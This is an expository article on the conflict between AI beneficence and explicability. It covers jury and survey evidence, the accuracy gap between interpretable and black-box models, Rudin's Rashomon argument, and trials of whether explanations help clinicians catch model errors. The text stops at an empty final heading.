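# Beneficence and explicability in AI: weighing the benefit of systems that no one can fully explain

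## What beneficence and explicability ask of an AI system

Beneficence and explicability are two principles of AI ethics. Beneficence means that an AI system should do good, measured by its benefits to people, such as more patients recovering or fewer loans going to people who cannot repay them. Explicability means that an AI system should be intelligible and that someone should be accountable for how it works. A system can satisfy both principles, but they conflict when the system with the best results is one that nobody can fully explain. Many such systems are built with deep learning, which derives a program's rules from large numbers of examples instead of having people write them.

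In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) put this choice to two citizens' juries in England. Each had 18 members, who heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. In one scenario, jurors chose between three systems for diagnosing stroke. The first was an expert system, which applies rules written by people. Anyone can trace its decisions from start to end, but it is less accurate than a human specialist. The second was a deep learning system that is more accurate than the specialist but gives no explanation. The third was as accurate as the specialist and partly explainable. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose deep learning, 5 the third system and none the expert system. For matching donor kidneys to patients, 33 chose deep learning. Fewer jurors chose deep learning outside medicine, with 9 wanting it to select job applicants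 and 8 to judge whether an offender would reoffend. For judging reoffending, 15 preferred the expert system.

The researchers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the votes are weak evidence about real products. Jurors also heard from a patient waiting for a kidney in the medical part, but from recruiters and criminal justice experts in the rest, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a larger body of survey work is consistent with their votes on medicine. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants cared most about understanding an AI system when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, but under those same conditions they chose accuracy over understanding if they could not have both. This is hard to reconcile with the jurors'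 vote on reoffending, where the stakes were high and most jurors still wanted at least a partial explanation.

### Where the two principles come from

Beneficence is a much older principle than explicability. It entered modern medical ethics through two American publications of the late 1970s. The Belmont Report set out a national commission's principles for research on human subjects, and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, named four principles. Respect for autonomy requires doctors to let competent patients decide about their own treatment. Beneficence requires doctors to act for the patient's good, and non-maleficence requires them not to cause harm. Justice concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed among people. Each principle binds unless another outweighs it, which leaves open how to weigh them in a given case.

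By 2018, companies, governments and research bodies had published many lists of principles for AI. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six of the best known, and *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) explained the comparison more fully. The six were the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, the general principles of the engineering body IEEE, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, a report by a committee of the UK House of Lords, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and civil society groups. Together they contained 47 principles. The four principles of medical ethics covered most of their content, but all six documents also called in some form for people to understand AI decisions and to hold someone accountable for them, which none of the four quite captured.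 *AI4People* added this as a fifth principle, called explicability.

Explicability combines intelligibility, which concerns how the system works, with accountability, which concerns who is responsible for the way it works. A system can have one without the other. A hospital may accept full liability for a system that no one on its staff understands, and a vendor may publish every line of a simple scoring rule while its contracts leave nobody answerable for the errors.

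Floridi and colleagues use an analogy to explain why AI needs the principle of explicability when medicine did not. In medical ethics, it is clear who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, people may be in either position. A few people design the technology, as doctors would a treatment, and almost everyone else receives it as a patient. The designers can see at least something of how the technology works, but other people usually cannot.

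The agreement among the six documents is real but partly reflects selection. Floridi and Cowls left out five of the 23 Asilomar principles and five of the Partnership's eight tenets as too narrow for their purpose, and they concede that every document came from either a global initiative or a western liberal democracy. The sorting was also inconsistent, since the European advisers' statement appeared as a call for accountability in 2018 and as a call for transparency in 2019. The framework still spread widely. The European Commission's expert group on AI, which included Floridi, largely adopted it in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and those guidelines influenced a recommendation by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, that reached 42 countries.

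### When the principles conflict

Floridi and Cowls present explicability as the principle that makes the other four workable. They argue that for AI to do good and avoid harm, people must be able to understand what good or harm it is doing to society, and how. Likewise, people can sensibly hand a decision to a machine only if they know how it would act in their place. After a bad outcome, they can do justice only if they know whom to hold responsible, which requires some understanding of why the outcome occurred.

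On this account explicability serves beneficence, which leaves much less room for the two to conflict. If the more explicable of two systems does at least as much good as the other, it is the better choice, since its explicability is a further advantage. A conflict arises only when the less explicable system does more good, as with the stroke system that most jurors chose. Beneficence alone is then no reason to reject the opaque system, provided people know that it does more good.

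People can know whether a system does good or harm without knowing how it works. A hospital can test a stroke system on a thousand past cases with known diagnoses and count the errors. Validation means testing a system's results on real cases for one stated use. It satisfies much of what Floridi and Cowls ask for under beneficence, because they ask for an understanding of the good or harm, not the mechanism. They also ask "in which ways" the system does good or harm, which includes, for instance, whether the errors fall mainly on one group of patients. Careful testing can reveal some of that too. It is still disputed whether explicability matters beyond helping people judge good and harm, and whether it is a principle at all.

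Accuracy is only a proxy for benefit. A correct diagnosis helps nobody if the doctor ignores it, and a wrong one does more damage if the doctor has stopped checking. One juror in Coventry worried that doctors would follow an almost always accurate machine even when it was wrong, especially if it offered no explanation. Decisions to stop treatment that can no longer help a patient are a harder case. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) notes that disputes over such decisions often arise because doctors are not open about what they expect and why they want to stop. An opaque system could therefore make these disputes worse even if its predictions were better. The same paper allows that higher accuracy may make up for this loss, but whether it does depends on the balance of harms in each setting and needs evidence there.

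People also lose benefits when a useful AI system goes unused. Floridi and colleagues list underuse of AI as a risk to society, alongside overuse and misuse, and warn that fear of overuse and misuse may lead to underuse. Their framework allows people to hand decisions to machines when a reason such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control, as long as people can take those decisions back.

### Opaque models, simple models and explanations after the fact

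An interpretable model is one simple enough in form that people can follow how it reaches each output. The example that Nussberger and colleagues give is a linear regression that predicts a health outcome from a person's age, weight and gender. Such a model multiplies each fact by a fixed number and adds up the results:

predicted score = *a* + *b* × age + *c* × weight + *d* × gender

Gender is entered as 0 or 1. Anyone who has the four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* can redo the sum by hand, see how much each fact contributed and work out what would have changed the answer.

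A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A deep learning model might draw on interactions among hundreds of variables, so that a patient's age has no single weight and its effect depends on body weight, medication, a blood result, and combinations of these that have no name. The line between black-box and explainable models is less clear than this definition suggests. A random forest, for example, combines the predictions of many small decision trees. Van der Veer and colleagues used one as their partly explainable system, since people can learn which variables affect its predictions but not how. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) counts random forests as black boxes.

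A post hoc explanation is an approximate account of how a black-box model reached its output, produced afterwards by a separate method. Some methods explain one output at a time. A saliency map colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for one patient and its average prediction, and divides it among the patient's features. If the average risk is 10% and this patient's is 25%, SHAP might attribute 9 of the extra 15 percentage points to blood pressure and 6 to age. Other methods describe the model as a whole, for example by plotting how its predictions change as one feature changes. All of these methods leave something out. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that they must, because an explanation completely faithful to the model would be the model itself.

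People who call a system opaque may have different obstacles in mind, and these need different remedies. One obstacle is secrecy. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of intensive care staff in 24 countries, a doctor with a background in anaesthesia described monitors whose algorithms belong to the manufacturer: "We just get a number." The manufacturer could remove this obstacle by publishing the algorithm, and a court could order it to. Where disclosure is too risky, Floridi and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

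Publishing a complex model does not make it understandable. *Artificial intelligence powers digital medicine* (2018) illustrates this with two programs for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. The designer of an older program wrote rules that looked for asymmetry and irregular borders, and could point to those rules. The designer of a newer one supplies labelled images of melanomas and harmless moles, and the training process produces the rules as millions of numbers. Even if these numbers were published, a dermatologist could not tell from them which features of a mole counted. Hatherley and colleagues add another source of opacity, the user's lack of technical knowledge, which training or an expert adviser can sometimes remedy.

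Hatherley and colleagues, following the philosopher Anders Søgaard, distinguish two kinds of opacity that arise from complexity. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell, by inspecting a model, how its training data led to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The final values are sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples. Inference opacity means that experts cannot tell why the model gives a certain output for a certain input, because it has far more parameters than a person can hold in mind. A model can have one without the other. For example, a doctor can read a short decision tree fitted to hospital records and see exactly why it flagged a patient, yet nobody may be able to say why training produced that tree rather than a slightly different one.

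### Different people need different explanations

By intelligibility, Floridi and Cowls mean that both experts, such as engineers, and non-experts, such as patients, can understand a system. One explanation will rarely suit both groups, as the stroke system shows.

Patients may have little interest in the software. One juror remarked that people who have had a stroke do not usually ask how the doctor diagnosed it. Jurors who voted for the partly explainable system hoped it would help patients lower their risk of another stroke, which requires facts about the patient's own health. Patients and families facing a hard choice also need reasons they can question. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 review of AI in neurosurgery, describes a surgeon who advises against operating on an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The surgeon can cite the patient's age and other illnesses, the aneurysm's shape and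 position, and its estimated risk of rupture, and the family can question each of these. People may make their reasons neater after the fact, as *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out, but a patient can at least discuss those reasons with the person who gives them.

The doctor has to decide whether to act on this output for this patient, often within minutes. Hatherley and colleagues report three worries that the philosopher Maya Krishnan identified: that a doctor who cannot follow the system's reasoning has no justification for accepting its advice, cannot spot bias or a spurious cue behind it, and cannot rationally settle a disagreement with it. Similar complaints appear in the online posts that *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) collects, though such posts show only that the worry exists, not how many doctors share it. A saliency map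 over the brain scan is relevant to the doctor's decision. Figures on how reliable the system is for similar patients might be too, and the doctor could use them without knowing how the system works.

A developer who wants to fix the system needs to see patterns across thousands of patients. An explanation of a single diagnosis may not reveal that the model has learned to rely on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. The developer will also want to trace such a fault back to the training data.

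To decide whether hospitals may use the system, the regulator needs evidence of how often it errs, for whom and under what conditions, and needs to know who is accountable for its errors. The Coventry jury asked, "Who is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong with fatal consequences?" Floridi and colleagues proposed a European agency to evaluate AI products scientifically and monitor them after release, much as the European Medicines Agency does with drugs. They also proposed a separate right for individuals to a clear explanation of how a decision about them was made, especially when something has gone wrong.

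## How much accuracy a transparent model gives up

Beneficence and explicability conflict mainly when a black-box model is more accurate than an interpretable one, and how often that happens depends on the kind of data. For tabular data about people, such as credit files and hospital records, an interpretable model is often only slightly less accurate and sometimes just as accurate. For images and text, the gap can be much larger.

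### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case that simplicity and accuracy conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. He had worked on both simple and complex models, as an inventor of CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees, and later of the random forest. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his view that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

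In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a transparent model usually doesn't have to give up accuracy, and she calls the belief that it must a myth. Her claim is limited to tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age or number of missed payments, and it applies above all where the outcome is partly a matter of chance.

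Part of her reply is that Breiman compared black boxes with the wrong simple models. In a linear regression, each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. But the risk that an offender will reoffend falls with age and then levels off, and no straight line can follow that. A generalized additive model replaces each fixed number with a curve:

predicted score = *a* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(weight) + *f*₃(gender)

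In an additive model, people can read each curve off a graph and see how much each fact contributed to the total. CART, a decision tree method published in 1984, chooses one split at a time by rule of thumb, so a small, accurate tree may exist even when CART's results are weak. Modern algorithms can search for the best small tree in seconds or minutes, which no computer could do in 1984.

Bruce Hoadley, one of Breiman's first commentators, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had already found such a middle ground. His models performed equally well on test data with 27 or 36 borrower characteristics, and his additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin argues that it is the norm.

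### Why a simple model is likely to exist

Her explanation for this starts from another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn it into mathematics. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* in a class for which

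*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε

Here *L*(*f*) is the model's error on the training data, *f*\* is the model in the class with the lowest error, and ε is a small margin that the analyst chooses. If the best decision tree gets 20% of cases wrong and ε is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 21% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to the set.

Noise enlarges this set. An outcome is noisy when the recorded facts do not settle it: two borrowers with identical files may differ because one later loses a job. In the simplest case, chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with the same probability ρ, which is below one half. A model that used to be wrong with probability *e* is now wrong either because it was right and the outcome flipped, or because it was wrong and the outcome did not flip. Its new expected error is

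(1 − *e*)ρ + *e*(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*e*

Every model gets worse, but the differences between models shrink to 1 − 2ρ times their original size. With ρ at 0.2, errors of 10% and 11.5% become 26% and 26.9%. The gap falls from 1.5 percentage points to 0.9, so the second model is now within a one-point margin of the first.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, by Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), describes how noisy data can lead analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so a complex model that fits the training data well tends to do worse on new data. When analysts see this in tests on held-out cases, they switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that class are good, because added complexity increases the number of bad models faster than the number of good ones. Across 19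 datasets, this share, called the Rashomon ratio, fell as the researchers allowed deeper trees or more terms in a linear model. When they added artificial noise to 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets (the sets of good models) rests mostly on such experiments, not on tight proofs.

It remains to show that a large set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose that a share *r* of a complex class is good, and that *m* simple models lie scattered through the class at random. The chance that at least one of them is good is roughly

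1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

With 500 simple models, this chance is 99% if one complex model in a hundred is good, 39% if one in a thousand is, and only 5% if one in ten thousand is. Semenova and colleagues call this random scattering artificial, since nobody picks a class of simple models by lottery. Their fuller argument replaces it with two assumptions. One is that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, within some distance δ. The other is that error changes smoothly, so that two models a distance δ apart differ in error by at most *K*δ, where *K* is a constant. The argument then runs as follows:

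1. Draw a ball of radius δ around the best model *f*\*. By smoothness, every model in the ball has an error of at most *L*(*f*\*) + *K*δ.
2. If *K*δ is no larger than ε, the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set.
3. By the closeness assumption, the ball contains at least one simple model, which is therefore in the Rashomon set too.
4. A larger Rashomon set has room for more such balls that do not overlap, and each of them contains a simple model of its own.

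Analysts can rarely check these assumptions directly on a real dataset, but they can compare how well several very different methods, such as a random forest, a neural network and a linear model, perform on the same data. If the methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search for a simple model is worth the effort.

A model that is simple in the theorem's sense, meaning that it comes from a smaller or less flexible class, may still be too hard for people to follow. For example, a function that takes only ten values can match any risk score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, but the groups of people who receive each value may be too complicated for anyone to describe. The theory gives a good reason to expect accurate simple models, but someone still has to find one and check that people can understand it.

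### The price of one more term

To find such a model, Rudin proposes choosing the *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × size(*f*)

A model's size is the number of its parts, such as the leaves of a decision tree or the rules in a list. The number λ is how much accuracy one would give up to have one fewer part. If λ is 0.01, another rule is added only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

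Suppose a tree with 5 leaves gets 20% of cases wrong and a tree with 9 leaves gets 17% wrong. At λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.25 and 0.26, so the smaller tree has the lower total. At λ = 0.005 they are 0.225 and 0.215, so the larger tree does. The analyst has to choose λ, and the right choice depends on the application, since three points of accuracy may matter a great deal in diagnosing stroke and very little in sorting post. The formula uses error on the training data, so the analyst still needs to test the chosen model on new cases.

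The CORELS algorithm produced a three-rule model for predicting whether someone in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this model is about as accurate on these data as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use widely and that draws on more than 130 factors.

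The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against complex models than it may appear. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if it were published. The result shows that a court can do without COMPAS, but it leaves open whether a well-trained complex model would do better than both COMPAS and the transparent model.

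A small model can also lose less accuracy when it moves from the laboratory to daily use. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Only about 3% of forms with three entries would contain one. This comparison somewhat overstates the small model's advantage, because one wrong entry among 130 may barely change the score, whereas a wrong count of prior offences can reverse the output of a three-rule list.

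### Measured gaps on tables of data

In 2018, FICO ran a contest in which entrants were told to build a black-box model that predicted loan defaults from credit data, and then to explain it. The organisers had not expected an interpretable model to compete, but Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes. However, the contest covered only one dataset, and this account comes from a member of a winning team.

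The accuracy gap is small in broader comparisons. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) trained four kinds of black-box model (random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 real datasets. They tuned each model and repeated the exercise on 20 random splits of the data, training on three quarters of the cases and testing on the rest. For comparison, they fitted an additive model and a linear model directly to the outcomes.

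The models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The black boxes averaged 0.917, the additive model 0.900 and the linear model 0.883. Out of every thousand such pairs, the additive model therefore misranked about 17 more than the black boxes did, and the linear model about 34 more.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A drug may be dangerous only in patients with weak kidneys, and separate curves for the drug and for kidney function cannot show this. Post hoc explanations that treat each feature separately have the same limit. When the researchers rebuilt a predictor from SHAP explanations of the black boxes, it scored 0.895, no better than the additive model. A user who understands a black box only through such explanations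 therefore learns about as much as an additive model would show, although the black box predicts better.

These figures are averages over a small, mixed group of datasets. AUC applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, which eight of the 13 datasets have, including ones on spam filtering, wine quality, diabetes and heart disease. The black-box score is also an average of four methods. A developer would choose the best one for each task, so the gap in practice may be somewhat wider.

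### Whether tabular foundation models have reopened the gap

Most of the evidence for Rudin's view predates tabular foundation models, a new kind of black box. Developers train these large neural networks in advance, typically on millions of artificial tables. The user then gives the model a table of past cases with known outcomes and a new case, and it predicts the new case's outcome without further training.

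*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared such models with older methods on four collections of datasets. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions for TabICLv2, a foundation model; CatBoost, which combines many decision trees; an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model; and logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes.

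| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Additive model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 76.4 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.0 |

The additive model does roughly as well against CatBoost as Rudin would predict. It loses two points of accuracy on TALENT, one on CC-18 and almost none on the other two. Its lead of four to eight points over logistic regression also supports her complaint that Breiman's simple models were too simple. But the foundation model beats the additive one by 1.4 to 5.1 points. If the cases are patients, a three-point gap is a real loss, because it means 30 more wrong predictions per thousand.

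In July 2025, Rudin wrote that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, and that her theory explains why they cannot. The newer results are evidence against so strong a claim, but they do not refute the theory. The collections mix noisy and clean tables, and much of the foundation model's lead may come from the clean ones. Eisenberg and colleagues also limited every method to 1,600 training cases, which probably favours a pretrained model. A bank with a million past loans might find a smaller gap.

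Eisenberg and colleagues tried to keep the new accuracy while making part of the model transparent. For each new case, their method uses a foundation model to pick up to 400 similar past cases, then fits a linear formula to them and uses it to make the prediction. The method came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on the four collections. Users can see how much each fact contributed to the score, but not why the foundation model treated those past cases as similar. A fact with no weight in the formula may still have influenced which cases the model picked.

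Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 datasets, their main version was right 82.87% of the time, against 83.05% for the original model. But the weights were so widely spread that a reader would have to inspect the equivalent of more than a quarter of the training cases to follow one prediction. A version that uses only the five nearest cases gives a list short enough to read, but its accuracy was 81.28%, nearly two points below the original model's, and a neural network still determined which cases counted as near. When Eisenberg and colleagues ran versions of this method with a newer foundation model, those versions scored up to 4.7 points below that model.

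### Why images and text are different

Rudin accepts that deep learning outperforms other methods in computer vision and language, and her theory suggests a reason. Outcomes in these problems involve little randomness. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, even if the rule for recognising it is extremely complicated. Models can therefore keep getting more accurate, and chance does not hide the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. The Rashomon set, the group of models that perform about equally well, may then be small, which weakens the argument that it contains a simple model.

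The inputs also differ, because a single pixel, unlike a column for age, means nothing by itself. A rule that used only five pixels would be short but useless. The model has to construct its own features, such as edges, textures and shapes, and these are hard to name. The same holds for text, where a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Language models complicate this further by producing text that looks like an explanation.

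Neural networks that classify images can be made partly interpretable. Rudin describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows, adding up these similarities to reach its answer. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes researchers built them from, but they are much less transparent than a scorecard. A user can see which patches the network matched, but the measure of similarity is still learned through deep learning.

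Medicine contains both kinds of problem. A brain scan holds most of the information needed to detect a bleed, and a simple model is likely to be less accurate at finding it than a complex one. Whether the patient will have another stroke within five years depends on events that no one has recorded, so a short list of risk factors may predict it nearly as well as any other model. A problem can also change from one kind to the other as more data becomes available. If a hospital adds scans and genetic tests to its records, some of what looked like chance may turn out to be a pattern that only a complex model can use.

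### The cost of building an interpretable model

Even when an interpretable model is just as accurate, it usually takes more work to build. With clean and complete data, an analyst can run a standard black-box method with little adjustment. For an interpretable model, someone who knows the field has to decide what would make the model readable to people in that field. This may mean using few rules, scoring in whole-number points, or requiring that predicted risk never fall as blood pressure rises. Each such constraint makes it harder for a computer to find the best model.

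Doctors have long built point scores by hand, and Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables to make one. Newer algorithms can build such scores in minutes if the number of variables is moderate. They still need meaningful variables and someone able to judge the result, and many organisations employ no one with that training. Researchers more often learn deep learning, and standard software offers little support for transparent models.

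The extra work that a transparent model takes can improve accuracy. Rudin's team used records going back to the nineteenth century to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires and explosions. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records had come about. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Benchmarks that give every method the same finished table leave out this benefit, so the measured gaps may overstate how much accuracy a transparent model gives up in a project where experts take part.

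Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs little compared with the harm a flawed model can do. This is persuasive for a tool that courts or hospitals will use on many thousands of people, since they can share the cost of building it. It is less persuasive for a small clinic, which may have to choose between a commercial black box and no system at all. Companies that charge for each prediction have little incentive to build transparent models, because they cannot earn much from three rules that anyone can copy. This is one reason Rudin looks to legal mandates.

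## Whether explanations help people catch a system's mistakes

A less accurate model does not always leave people worse off, because a doctor, judge or loan officer often decides how to use its output. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* that patients may sometimes do better with an interpretable system than with a more accurate black box, since their health depends on what doctors do with the output. They are answering critics who hold that preferring simpler but less accurate systems puts patients at risk.

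Doctors may leave a black box unused. People often reject a system's advice after seeing it make even a minor mistake. This tendency, known as algorithm aversion, is most common among experts and people who find the system opaque. The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that even if doctors' preference for systems they understand is a prejudice, developers have reason to respect it when it determines whether hospitals use the technology at all. The preference may also be sound. In a study the philosophers cite, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious regions of a slide, which the pathologists would then judge themselves. For that job, knowing why the software chose a region can matter more than how often it is right. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard want hospitals to stop assuming that the more accurate system is always better, not to reject black boxes.

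### The accuracy of the person and the system together

A short calculation shows how much interpretability would have to achieve. Suppose that a model is right with probability *a*. Its user catches a share *c* of its errors and replaces them with the right answer, but wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct outputs. The two together are right with probability

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term covers the correct outputs the user leaves alone, and the second covers the errors the user corrects. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

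A black box with *a* = 0.92 gets 920 of 1,000 cases right and 80 wrong. A user with *w* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10 changes about 18 of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects 8 of the errors, leaving about 910 cases right, a joint accuracy of 0.910. An interpretable model with *a* = 0.89 gets 890 cases right, and the user again spoils about 18, leaving 872. To reach 910, the user has to correct about 37 of the model's 110 errors, so *c* must rise to about 0.34, more than three times the rate for the black box. If the interpretable model is only one point less accurate than the black box, as is common with tabular data, *c* needs to reach only about 0.20.

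In this example, the user of the black box lowers accuracy, since the model alone would have got 920 cases right. A user improves on the model only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, so here the user would have to catch more than 23% of the model's errors.

Algorithm aversion raises *w*, the share of correct outputs that doctors wrongly override. Small changes in *w* have a large effect on joint accuracy because correct outputs far outnumber errors. If doctors wrongly override 5% of the black box's correct outputs but only 2% of the interpretable model's, joint accuracy is about 0.88 with either, even when *c*, the share of errors they catch, is 0.10 for both. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's argument therefore holds for plausible numbers. However, an explanation that makes doctors more willing to accept good advice may also make them more willing to accept bad advice, which lowers *c*,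 and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Trials in which the system is wrong on purpose

The best-known test of explanations in medicine is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short case descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. An AI model rated how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half the clinicians also saw a saliency map, or heat map, of each X-ray.

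The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

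| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of accuracy (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better), so the trial doesn't settle whether they help a little. The heat maps pointed to the wrong part of the body, yet even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI. Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand what a heat map means before they can use it to spot a fault. Clinicians working from the vignettes also couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague, so they may catch more errors on a ward.

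Few other researchers have tested explanations this way. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging systems. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong outputs. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, the researchers deliberately included images the system had misclassified, and clinicians went along with the system on 86% of them. In the other, diagnostic accuracy fell as explanations became more detailed.

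Both studies that found a benefit tested something more than a standard explanation. One used "frictional" AI, which makes it harder to accept an output without thinking. The other used "judicial" explanations, which set out the case for competing diagnoses, as opposing lawyers would. Explanations may help when they make the user compare alternatives, but two studies are too few to settle the matter. The wider literature is also weak. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

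### The average gain over AI without explanations

There is more evidence on overall performance, which combines the effects on *c* and *w*. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people chose among fixed answers. People with AI and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, but only 0.09 better than people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation. A gain of 0.09 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

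Even this small gain may be an overestimate. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias it was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Haag also found no significant difference among explanations that show which features mattered, those that show similar cases, and those that show what would have changed the output.

Explanations have had similarly mixed effects in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and fell in two. In a trial that Ud Din and colleagues rate among the more reliable, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps.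 The gain from adding heat maps was too small to distinguish from chance. In another study, 45 doctors used AI with heat maps in a working emergency department but did not change their diagnoses in response.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports one of the more favourable results. It tested 76 dermatologists using a system whose explanations resembled a dermatologist's. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas caught and the share of harmless moles cleared, rose from 79.9% with the AI's answer alone to 82.7% with explanations. That gain could offset much of a typical gap in accuracy between a black box and an interpretable model. But while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

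Most of this research tests post hoc explanations, usually heat maps. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard expect little from such explanations because highlighting part of a breast scan, for example, gives a doctor who disagrees with the output little reason to accept it. Hatherley has since co-written a defence of post hoc explanations. Ud Din and colleagues classed only four of their 51 studies as testing intrinsically interpretable methods. The disappointing trials therefore count against heat maps more than against scorecards and short rule lists, whose effect on *c* remains largely unmeasured.

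### Confidence without accuracy

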